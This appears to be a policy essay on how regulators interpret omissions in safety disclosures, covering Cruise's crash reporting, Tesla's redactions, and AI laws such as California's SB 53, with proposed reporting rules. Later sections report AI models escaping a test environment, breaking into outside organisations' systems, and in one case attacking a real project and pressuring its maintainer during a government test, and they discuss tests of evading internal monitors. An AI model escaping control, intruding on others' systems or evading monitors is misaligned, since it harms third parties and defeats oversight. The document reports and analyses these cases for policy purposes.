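The city officials didn't need to be suspicious to notice the dragging, which was immediately clear to them from the end of the video. One asked whether the car had stopped and then moved again, and they had the engineer replay the video as many as six times. Two of the four Cruise employees present had never seen the video before either, and one described the car's second movement as a "jolt of lightning".

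It is less clear how much of the video the DMV saw. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that the footage it was shown ended when the car first stopped. Several Cruise employees remembered playing all of it, though one agreed with the DMV. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm whose clients were Cruise and GM, thought Cruise had probably played or tried to play the full video, but that connection problems may well have hidden the dragging. The firm could not settle the matter by examining the engineer's computer, and it did not interview any regulators. The legal scholar Smith (2024) noticed that the firm's own report omitted any mention of GM's internal discussions, though it quoted Cruise's at length.

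The phone call to the CPUC is also in dispute. Ashlyn Kong, the analyst who took it, swore in *Declaration of Ashlyn Kong in Support of Order to Show Cause* (2023) that Cruise's representative told her the car had stopped immediately and that he did not offer her any video. He told Quinn Emanuel that he had offered video and she had declined, and some of Cruise's internal messages support him. By both accounts, he did not mention the dragging.

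### When the regulators became suspicious

NHTSA's officials showed no sign of suspicion at their meeting with Cruise, even though the video they were shown cut out before the important part. They thanked Cruise for getting in touch so quickly and remarked that video was worth a thousand words. As the meeting ended, the agency emailed Cruise a link for uploading the file, which was probably routine. NHTSA later said that it discovered the omission by watching the video it requested.

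On October 5, the CPUC asked Cruise for video and other information and gave it two weeks to reply, which does not suggest that it suspected anything urgent. According to a timeline by the blogger Luu, Forbes published an article on October 6 that mentioned the dragging in its headline and cited a local politician.

The DMV was suspicious before it had the full video. On October 10 it demanded footage from nine cameras, running well past the car's first stop. Three days later Cruise showed it a longer recording from only six cameras, without the angles that showed the second movement most clearly. One official said it felt as though Cruise had skipped something. The DMV insisted on the nine-camera version, and Cruise uploaded it that day. But the DMV had made its demand four days after the Forbes article, and it said it had learned of the second movement from another agency, which its spokesperson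 identified to CalMatters (2023) as NHTSA.

There is no evidence that any regulator worked out from Cruise's silence that the car had dragged someone. They learned this from the video, other officials or possibly the press. On October 11, DMV staff told Kong and her colleagues that they were trying to get a longer video, so the CPUC also had some reason for doubt before its own copy arrived.

Receivers in the secret-number game made a different mistake, because they could see that information was missing. When an account of a crash ends with the car stopping, nothing is obviously missing. Even a regulator who always assumed the worst about missing information would have had to think to ask whether the car had moved again.

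### The penalties

On October 24 the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without drivers. In its order on the commercial service, it said that the cars might be unsafe after a collision and that Cruise had broken a rule against misrepresenting safety information by failing to disclose the car's second movement.

According to the CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023), a company can break the rule against misleading the commission by omitting facts essential to understanding an event, even if it did not intend to mislead anyone. The commission also objected to a blog post in which Cruise claimed to have "proactively shared" the full video. A second analyst, Dilgassa (2023), swore that Cruise had provided the video only in response to her data request. Cruise first offered to pay $75,000 but eventually paid the maximum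 of $112,500, which Claims Journal (2024) breaks down as $7,500 for each of the 15 days it withheld the information.

NHTSA's case concerned written reports. On its form, the agency asks for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", and Cruise left the dragging out of the reports due one day and ten days after the crash. NHTSA already had the video when Cruise filed the first report, but its *Consent Order* of September 2024 still imposed a $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of extra reporting. Companies apparently have to describe an event in the written report even when the regulator already has it on video.

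The reason for the omission is harder to establish. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the first report, and company lawyers reviewed it. The paralegal later filed the second without a lawyer's review, stating that there were no updates. But notes show that staff preparing for the NHTSA meeting considered the dragging the "biggest issue candidly". Two employees also told Quinn Emanuel they had heard that a colleague was relieved when the DMV did not ask about it. After reviewing more than 205,000 documents and interviewing 88 people, the firm concluded that the evidence so far did not establish an intent to mislead, and it blamed poor leadership and bad judgement.

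Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced a $500,000 fine in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, along with a three-year agreement under which prosecutors could revive the charge if Cruise broke its terms. Companies settle for many reasons, so the agreement does not prove that Quinn Emanuel was wrong. But if investigators with full access to a company's messages can't agree on why it left something out, a reader who has only the report is unlikely to be able to tell.

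The three payments came to about $2.1 million. Losing the permits probably did the company more harm, but the DMV had suspended them partly because of how the car behaved, so nobody can say how much of that harm the omission caused.

### Withheld evidence and half-truths in law

Courts have their own rules for interpreting silence. In the English case *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop, where the apprentice removed the stones. When the goldsmith did not produce them in court, the judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality unless he did. This is called an adverse inference, and Milgrom's buyer makes essentially the same inference about missing data.

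The inference was reasonable because it was clear that the stones existed and that the shop had taken them. Modern American courts are more careful when evidence may have disappeared by accident. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, if a party loses electronic records it should have kept, a court may presume that they were unfavourable only if the party intended to deprive its opponent of them. The rule's drafters explained that records lost through carelessness could have helped either side. The missing-evidence model similarly allows for senders who have no evidence to show.

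Securities law instead distinguishes pure omissions from half-truths. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), shareholders sued a company that owned oil-storage terminals for not warning them about an international limit on sulphur in shipping fuel, which threatened demand for its tanks. The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a pure omission cannot support a claim under Rule 10b-5(b), a central anti-fraud rule. Shareholders need a half-truth, a statement that is misleading because of what the speaker left out. The court compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert.

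Even after the ruling, the government can enforce disclosure requirements, and a separate statute makes companies liable for omitting required facts from the registration statement for a sale of shares. NHTSA did not need to show a half-truth either, because its form called for a description of what happened after the crash. But if Kong's account of the phone call is right, Cruise's statement that the car had stopped immediately was a half-truth much like the child's.

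A system card can omit a subject entirely, such as test contamination, or it can come closer to a half-truth by describing a model as rarely deceptive while leaving out the one test in which it often deceived. California's SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. A serious half-truth could plausibly violate that ban, but silence on a topic the law does not require a developer to cover probably would not.

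### Tesla's blacked-out crash reports

NHTSA publishes the crash reports it collects, but companies can ask it to withhold parts as confidential business information. The agency still receives the full account, so a redaction affects only what the public sees. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* reports that, for most of a year, Tesla was the only operator of automated cars to redact the whole description of every crash.

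Some outsiders assumed that omissions were deliberate concealment. Two months after Tesla's robotaxi service launched in Austin, when it had reported three crashes, Electrek published an article titled *Tesla is trying to hide 3 Robotaxi accidents*.

In May 2026 Tesla removed the redactions from all 17 of its robotaxi crash descriptions, which let readers check their assumptions about the crashes. Electrek found that most were not the automated system's fault, though a few were worrying. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two crashes that happened while a remote human operator was driving. In one, the car went up a curb and hit a metal fence. In the other, it hit a construction barricade at about 9 miles per hour. Remote staff at other companies usually advise the software rather than drive.

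Most of the redactions therefore did not hide failures of Tesla's software. The remote-driving crashes were embarrassing for a different reason, which outsiders would have struggled to guess.

Tesla's consistency also limited what readers could infer. If a company redacts the descriptions of only some crashes, each redaction suggests that the crash was worse than those it described. Tesla redacted every description, so readers could learn nothing about a particular crash from its redaction. They could still ask why Tesla wanted this policy when its competitors did not have one, but the answer would concern Tesla's overall record or attitude.

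The change in May did not cover all of Tesla's reports. By September 2026, descriptions of robotaxi crashes were readable. For example, The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces one about a car that hit a pothole in Dallas at 29 miles per hour, after which a rider reported seeking medical care. But Tesla was still blacking out almost everything in its reports on driver-assistance systems, which require a human driver to supervise. According to Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, journalists have been matching these reports one by one to fatal crashes that the news had covered as ordinary accidents.

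Two of the redacted reports concern Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. People died in both crashes, and Tesla redacted the reasons the cars had stopped, according to Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*. In November, Tesla also redacted its answers to 21 questions from NHTSA about its new Cybercab. Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, found that the public version of those answers contained no information.

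Crash reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation in October 2024 that covered about 2.4 million Teslas (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). A year later, the agency opened an audit because Tesla had filed numerous reports several months or more after the crashes (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025). Officials can detect late reports fairly easily by comparing the crash date with the report date, but they can't use this method to find crashes that a company never reports.

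Outsiders cannot tell how well NHTSA reads the parts of incident reports they can't see, so some look for other evidence. In a June letter, Senator Markey's office (2026) told the agency that Tesla's safety data had serious statistical problems and quoted former employees whose work had included watching videos from the cars.

### AI models in other organisations' systems

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped a controlled test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had got into the systems of three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Anthropic found a fourth incident only in August, so a legal duty to report in July would not have revealed it.

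California's new law did not compel OpenAI's disclosure. State officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The statute's definition of a "critical safety incident" suggests why. It covers four kinds of event:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights, if it results in death or bodily injury
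- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to elicit it

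A break-in at another company that injures nobody and does limited damage does not fit any of the first three. The fourth covers deception of the developer, so a model could break into an outside organisation without meeting it. Even if the model also deceived its developer, officials would still have to decide what the test was designed to elicit and how much the incident revealed about catastrophic risk.

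Under this reading, SB 53's reporting rule would not require the developer to report a similar break-in. Someone who knows that California requires incident reports but doesn't know the threshold could easily take the absence of a report as good news, much as diners in Los Angeles may have misread a missing hygiene card. In any case, California keeps these reports from the public.

OpenAI has since asked California to expand SB 53 to cover incidents like its own. Ziosi (2026) also argues in *Trust but Verify*, a November report on how to implement the law, that the state must make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

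### Two accounts of the UK test

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests AI models. In July 2026 it was running a cybersecurity test when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and tried to pressure its maintainer. Both organisations published accounts of the incident in October. The institute had designed the test and Anthropic had built the model, so each had a reason to stress the other's part in what went wrong.

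In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI said that no harm had resulted. It also replayed the scenario and found that the model attacked just as often when told that the target was a real, unrelated person, so a simple misunderstanding about the target does not seem to explain its behaviour. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, Anthropic noted that the test had run with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. It did not use these test conditions to excuse the model's conduct, which it called "a severe form of dishonesty".

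These findings are compatible, and a reader needs both to judge how likely the same thing is to happen in ordinary use. A reader can also compare accounts from two parties with different interests, as NHTSA could check Cruise's report against the video. In this case, one of the senders was a government body with its own reputation to protect.

### What regulators can do that laboratory receivers could not

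A regulator can demand the missing item, which a receiver in a laboratory experiment cannot do, and in the Cruise case all three agencies eventually did. A regulator can also decide in advance what a complete report contains, as NHTSA did with its form. A company that then leaves out a required fact has broken a rule, and the regulator can punish the company without working out what the omission implied.

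But officials need a way to learn that something is missing. NHTSA found out within days by asking for the recording, and would have done so even if everyone at the meeting had trusted Cruise completely. METR's request for transcripts had a similar effect at Anthropic. Routine requests for the underlying records reveal omissions even when the officials making them are as trusting as the students at Harvard.

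Fines deter omissions less when omissions are rarely discovered. If a company expects one omission in ten to be discovered, and each discovery to cost the $2.1 million that Cruise paid, the expected cost of an omission is $210,000. That is little to a company with a large business to protect. Losing a permit is a more serious threat, but SB 53 does not require developers to hold one.

The cases above are also a biased sample, because people are far more likely to discover an omission that hides a serious problem. Suppose companies leave something out of 100 reports, and 20 of these omissions hide a serious problem. If half of those 20 come to light but only two of the 80 harmless ones do, the public will hear of 12 cases, ten of them serious. A regulator who generalized from those cases would conclude that 83 percent of omissions hide a serious problem, when only 20 percent do.

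Regulators can reduce this bias by examining all of a company's reports, as two of these cases show. Before signing the consent order, Cruise reviewed all its past crash reports and, according to NHTSA, added necessary details to four others. All four concerned low-speed crashes without severe injuries, which probably would never have made the news. Tesla's 17 robotaxi descriptions were also a complete set, and most were fairly innocuous. In both cases, the omissions were found without anyone first selecting the worst ones, although neither company is typical and Cruise did its own review.

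## Which disclosure rules help readers interpret omissions

A rule that only tells developers to disclose more may leave readers just as confused. Some readers don't notice omissions, and others notice them but can't tell why the information is missing. In an experiment at Harvard, receivers who knew why senders were silent still judged them too favorably. At least six kinds of rule could each help with at least one of these problems. Legislators have adopted parts of some of them, but nobody has tested any of them on readers of system cards.

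California is a useful case because officials there are still working out how to apply SB 53. In their November report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and twelve co-writers call the law's approach "trust but verify", meaning that companies design their own risk management and publish evidence about it, and government bodies check their claims. They treat some basic choices as open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their safety frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. They want the state to become better at evaluating models and to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. According to the author list, one co-writer has since moved to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and another to Anthropic.

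So far the law relies more on trust than on verification. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, objects that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance. Enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, and journalists and officials can only be suspicious of omissions they have noticed.

### A template in which every blank shows

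Under a fixed template, developers answer the same questions about every model. A developer that gives no result for a question must enter one of three reasons: not tested, tested but withheld, or not applicable. A reader who has never heard of test contamination would at least see that there was a question about it and that the developer gave no result.

The reasons given for blanks matter as much as making the blanks visible. In the earlier example where three quarters of senders have evidence, a rational receiver must estimate every silent sender's quality at 1/3. If the reasons are truthful, the receiver can estimate untested senders' quality at their true average of 1/2. A sender who writes "withheld" has admitted that the evidence exists, so the unravelling argument applies again and, if disclosure is free, all but the worst should prefer to publish. But receivers could still infer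 too little from an omission, as they did at Harvard, so a template alone won't solve that problem.

A disclosure rule can limit selective reporting, provided it names the tests. In the urn experiment by Farina and colleagues, the correlation between the urn's colour and receivers' guesses was 0.15 when senders chose three balls from fifty, and 0.59 when they had only three balls to begin with. A regulator who names three tests in advance puts a developer in roughly the same position as the senders with only three balls. The gain depends on how many results the developer could otherwise choose from. When senders chose from ten balls, the correlation was 0.62, so fixing the choice in advance would not have helped.

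Some AI rules already work partly like this. The EU code comes with a Model Documentation Form, which Sidley's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes as a way for developers to record what the AI Act requires. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists eleven items for a large developer's transparency report, including the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer that used none presumably has to say so. The Senate version of the Illinois General Assembly's SB 315 also requires machine-readable summaries of risk assessments, which would let a program compare what several companies left blank.

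Any fixed list will quickly go out of date because developers keep retiring benchmarks, but it will last longer if it consists of questions rather than named benchmarks. Charnock and colleagues suggest asking whether a company's internal models generally run without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days, and what proportion of changes to its training process a human expert reviews. These questions will make sense for several generations of models.

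A developer could also lie about why it left an item blank. Saying nothing about a test might break no rule, but a false "not tested" is a statement, and SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk and fines large developers up to $1 million per violation.

### Redactions that carry a reason

The California Legislature allowed developers to redact the documents they must publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. Developers must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version and keep the full text for five years. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois bill have almost the same wording.

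A description of redacted material helps readers more when it is specific. Readers learn little from "redacted for security" except that something is missing. A description such as "one page on how testers got past our monitoring, removed because we still use it" also discloses the unfavorable result, that the testers succeeded, without revealing their method. The law requires such a description only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", so a developer can argue that even the description is too sensitive.

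Laboratory evidence only moderately supports marking omissions. People trust a source less when it openly refuses to disclose something, but participants who saw a visible blank still overestimated the missing value. Marking some omissions may also make readers think the rest of the document is complete.

A bigger gap in the rule is that it covers only information that a developer redacts, while SB 53 requires only summaries of risk assessments and their results. A company that leaves an awkward test out of its summary may have redacted nothing and so owe no explanation. If visibly withholding information reduces trust, the company is better off omitting the test than including it and justifying the redactions. A template closes most of this gap because its questions remain visible even if the developer doesn't answer them.

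Developers may also redact too much, which the law firm ZwillGen warns could undercut the purpose of their disclosures. They risk little by redacting an extra page, because the law doesn't require anyone outside the company to read the full text, and its civil penalties apply only to large developers. In principle, the attorney general could challenge redactions that aren't "necessary", and the five-year rule preserves the evidence.

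### A list of the tests planned and run

Readers who see three excellent results need to know whether the developer ran three tests or fifty. Developers have little reason to volunteer this, as Rappoport's theory implies. A rule could require each developer to list its tests, with dates, before running them, and later to account for every one.

There is some evidence from medicine that such lists reveal selective reporting. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues took 74 antidepressant trials that drug companies had registered with the US Food and Drug Administration and looked for them in medical journals. The agency considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals had published 37 of those. Of the other 36, only three were published with results that matched the agency's judgment. The rest were unpublished or written up as though the drug had worked. A reader of the journals would have thought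 94 percent of the trials were positive, but the agency considered only 51 percent positive.

Readers need a count of the results as well as the number of tests. Receivers in the urn experiment always knew the size of the pool, but they still discounted selected evidence too little. A count would make the arithmetic easier. In the earlier example of an invented developer, a reader who sees the best three of fifty results, all excellent, can be only 53 percent sure the model is safe. If the developer adds that ten of the fifty were excellent, the figure falls to about 1 percent, because a safe model would average 22 or 23 excellent results and an unsafe one would average five.

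Farina and colleagues compare compressed formats of this kind to nutrition labels and bond ratings. They caution that compression loses information and that somebody has to verify the compressed figure. A developer could also pad its total with easy tests, which is a reason to combine the count with a template that names some of the tests.

None of the three state laws requires a list of tests. California's comes closest, requiring large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess dangerous capabilities and then to summarise the assessments they made under it. A patient reader can compare the two documents for omissions. The developer may change the framework but must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. A developer could therefore remove a test from the framework after a bad result, and the public might not learn of the change until a month later.

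Developers would reasonably object that they run enormous numbers of automated tests during training, and that a full list would be useless to readers and helpful to competitors. A sensible rule would therefore cover only the tests that inform a decision to release a model or use it widely inside the company, and would list repeated runs of one test as a single entry with a count.

### One entry filled in

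Here is how an entry might look with the template, marked redactions and test list combined. The company and all the figures are invented.

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What did the test examine? | Whether the model can get past the software that monitors it inside the company |
| When did the developer list it? | March 3, before the first run, as one of 14 planned tests of loss of control |
| How many runs? | Six planned, eight completed, all eight included below |
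| Which version? | An earlier version in five runs, the released version in three |
| Result | The monitor missed 4% to 19% of attempts, and 11% on average for the released version |
| Redaction | One page on the methods that worked. Reason: cybersecurity, because the monitor is still in use |
| Result with several copies of the model cooperating | Not tested. The company had no suitable test environment before release |
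| Result from an outside evaluator | Tested but withheld. Reason: trade secrets |
| Result for the downloadable version | Not applicable. The company has not released one |

An ordinary system card might have given only the 11 percent figure. Readers have reason to ask whether the developer ran the test two extra times in the hope of a better score. But it counted all eight runs, so the extra two cannot have replaced a bad result. The missing page describes how to evade the monitor, but readers can still see how often the model succeeded. They cannot conclude anything either way from the cooperation test.

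The outside evaluator's withheld score is the most worrying omission. The score exists, and although trade secrets might justify withholding the evaluator's methods, they are a poor reason to withhold the score itself. A regulator who can ask only one question should ask for that score.

### The case against simply requiring more

In 1985 Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed that a duty to disclose test results can lead a seller not to test. Suppose half of all models are safe and worth 10 to customers, and half have a flaw that makes them worthless. The developer must spend 1 on a test to learn which kind it has. Customers reason correctly and pay what they expect the model to be worth.

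Suppose an AI system is worth 10 to customers without a certain flaw and nothing with it, both cases are equally likely, and testing for the flaw costs the developer 1. If publication is optional and customers cannot see who has tested, they expect the developer to test and take silence as a sign of the flaw. A silent developer then earns nothing, while one that tests earns 4 on average, so the developer tests. If the law instead requires developers to publish every result they have, silence means that there was no test, and customers pay the average value of 5. The developer therefore earns more by not testing.

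| Rule | Average profit with a test | Profit without a test | Does the developer test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication optional, testing invisible | 4 | 0 | Yes |
| Publication of every result compulsory | 4 | 5 | No |
| Publication optional, but the developer must say truthfully whether it tested | 4 | 5 | No |

The last row shows a weakness in the template, because a developer can use a believable "not tested" as an excuse. Without a test, nobody finds out which models have the flaw, and the developer can't fix it.

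Naive customers make it harder to choose between optional and compulsory publication. Under either rule, they pay 5 for a model whose developer publishes no test results. If publication is optional, the developer tests its models, publishes good results, hides bad ones and earns 6.5 on average. It knowingly sells flawed models for 5. Compulsory publication would prevent this deception, but the developer would also stop testing.

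Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell later found a similar trade-off for product risks. Mandatory disclosure gives consumers more of the information firms have, but it also leads firms to learn less about those risks. Mandatory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect if firms must pay for all the harm their products cause, even when they are not at fault. This liability rule is close to Grossman's warranty.

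A government can instead require the test itself. California does this in part, since a large developer must run any test it commits to in its own framework. But the developer writes the framework and can commit to little. Under recommendations that Governor Newsom released on November 18, the state would set baseline standards and require independent safety testing during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). A developer that reported "not tested" would then be admitting a violation wherever the baseline required a test.

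Developers could still respond by making the tests easier. Farina and colleagues cite a 2003 study of public report cards for heart surgery, which found that providers began avoiding high-risk patients and that sicker patients ended up worse off. Nobody has measured whether disclosure laws have changed how AI developers test. The effect is probably weakest for coding and other abilities that help sell a model, because developers want those scores anyway, and likely stronger for risks that customers never ask about.

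Requiring more disclosure also makes documents longer. Farina and colleagues note that letting senders show more of their evidence, which in theory always helps receivers, could hurt if the real limit is the receiver's attention. The experiment with long sums also showed that people trust their own reading of a complicated report too much. Adding 100 compulsory pages to a 319-page card might therefore make bad news easier to hide. A short template at the front of each card, with the same questions in the same order, would avoid some of this.

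Finally, some details are dangerous to publish. If a law required publication anyway, staff might stop writing such things down.

### Fuller disclosure to regulators and auditors

Public readers usually cannot tell whether a withheld detail is harmless, but someone who has read it can, and may be able to say so without revealing it, as METR did in its August review of Anthropic. All four main AI disclosure regimes give some people more information than the public gets, though the recipients vary between regimes.

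| | Public | Government | Who sees the unredacted version of published documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework and transparency reports | Incident reports and regular summaries of risks from internal use | Nobody outside the company, unless officials obtain it |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same | The same | The same |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The same, plus a redacted audit report | The same, plus the redacted audit report | The auditor |
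| EU code of practice | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce risk | A Model Report on each of the riskiest models, and incident reports | The EU's AI Office |

The EU regulator gets its information earliest, because developers who sign the code provide the Model Report before they put a model on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Charnock and colleagues quote a measure requiring the report to describe the model's use in developing, overseeing and evaluating other models. They would extend this approach to internal models. The public would get summaries, and regulators or auditors would get the details under confidentiality agreements. Some facts, such as which family a model belongs to, could go to regulators first and to the public after a short delay.

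Charnock and colleagues' proposal addresses the worry about competitors better than the worry about embarrassment. They concede that a summary cannot stop a regulator from finding a company's practices alarming, but reply that the company is better off learning of the problem before it becomes an incident. That may be true, but it will not persuade every legal department.

Illinois has the only American AI law that requires outside audits. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that large developers must commission an audit every year from 2028 and publish a redacted copy of the report, with a summary, within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor must explain every deviation from the law's requirements. Under the bill the Illinois Senate passed, auditors see the unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes, although the developer may make them read these on its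 premises and forbid them to take notes. The developer pays the auditor but may not tie the fee to the findings. The report must describe the information the auditor reviewed.

State officials may see much the same redacted audit report as everyone else. DLA Piper (2026) found no provision that gives the Illinois agency, or any other state body, an explicit right to an unredacted copy, although the company must keep one for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward. A compliance audit is also limited because a developer can comply perfectly with an undemanding framework.

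The public may become less wary once it hears that an auditor is involved, much as buyers in the laboratory did when they heard that sellers were competing. Auditors could reduce this danger by publishing one sentence on whether anything in the redacted passages weakens their conclusions. That sentence would tell readers what they most need to know about a redaction, at almost no risk. METR had the right to disclose something similar in its November review.

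California has begun to build a supply of AI auditors through two recently signed laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Governor Newsom's recommendations would require independent verification. Members of Congress are also considering audits in a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act.

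### A default rating for silence

Some readers will see a blank marked "withheld" and still overestimate the model. A regulator could help them by publishing a default rating that applies whenever a developer gives no result. This might work where the table of disclosure rates at Harvard failed, because readers would not have to work out for themselves what the blank implies, but no experiment has tested it.

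The earlier model of naive receivers gives a rough idea of how publishing a rating for silent senders could affect disclosure. If 40 percent of receivers are naive and assume a silent sender's result is 0.5, senders hide the bottom 29 percent of results. If the naive receivers instead adopt a published rating d, senders hide results below 2cd/(1 + c), where c is the share of receivers who are naive. A rating of 0.2 therefore reduces the hidden part to 11 percent. The results that remain hidden average about 0.06, so a regulator who wanted an accurate rating would have to lower it again, and more senders would then disclose.

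AI has only informal versions so far of rules that assign a default rating to missing information. Wan and colleagues score a blank as zero in their transparency index, and Anthropic counted a missing answer in its staff survey as negative. New York will publish a list of the large developers that have filed the required disclosure statement, which in effect rates each one as having filed or not.

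Giving every omission the same harsh rating would be unfair to developers with nothing to hide, because it would treat a small company that could not afford a test like a large one that hid a bad result. The rating could instead depend on which of the template's three reasons the developer gives. "Withheld" could carry a low rating, "not tested" a middling one and "not applicable" none. A developer could be exempt from the low rating if its auditor confirms that the withheld result is acceptable and would be dangerous to publish.

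The middling rating would also weaken the incentive to avoid testing. In the example above, a developer earns 4 if it tests and 5 if it admits it has not tested. If untested models sold for only 3, the developer would test. But customers who reason correctly will pay 5 for an untested model, because that is its average value, so the rating would need backing, such as a rule that government purchasers must use it. The rating would also be unfair where testing is expensive. If the test cost 6, the developer would still not run it and would lose 2 for no benefit. Regulators should therefore reserve such ratings for tests that every developer they cover can reasonably run.

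### Showing later what the gaps concealed

Feedback after every round was the remedy that clearly worked in the secret-number game. Regulators and users get very little feedback of this kind. The annual incident reports due in California from 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029 will contain anonymised totals, so nobody will be able to match them to a particular omission in an earlier document.

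The state laws require developers to keep redacted information for five years, but they do not require anyone to review it at the end of that time. New York could perhaps go further without a new statute, because its office may consider additional publication requirements that promote transparency, including for information after a critical safety incident.

An official or auditor could open a random sample of old redactions and withheld results each year and publish what they contained. If the content is still dangerous, saying whether it was unfavourable would be enough. The sample has to be random because people otherwise hear mainly about the worst cases. In the earlier example, 83 percent of the omissions that became public hid a serious problem, compared with 20 percent of all omissions. A random sample of 20 would nearly always contain between one and seven serious cases, giving an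 estimate of 5 to 35 percent, which is imprecise but much closer to the true rate.

Delaying disclosure by a year or two, with exceptions that an auditor approves, seems a reasonable compromise. Companies would say that a trade secret still needs protection after a year, and readers might say that they no longer care about a five-year-old model. Readers would learn more about the developer's habits than about the old model, and habits probably change more slowly than models.

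The published results should be broken down by developer and by the reason given for each redaction, because readers can apply a specific rate to the next document more easily than a general impression that redactions are often bad. If redactions labelled "trade secrets" had covered an unfavourable result six times out of ten at one company and once in ten at another, readers could apply those rates to each company's next card.
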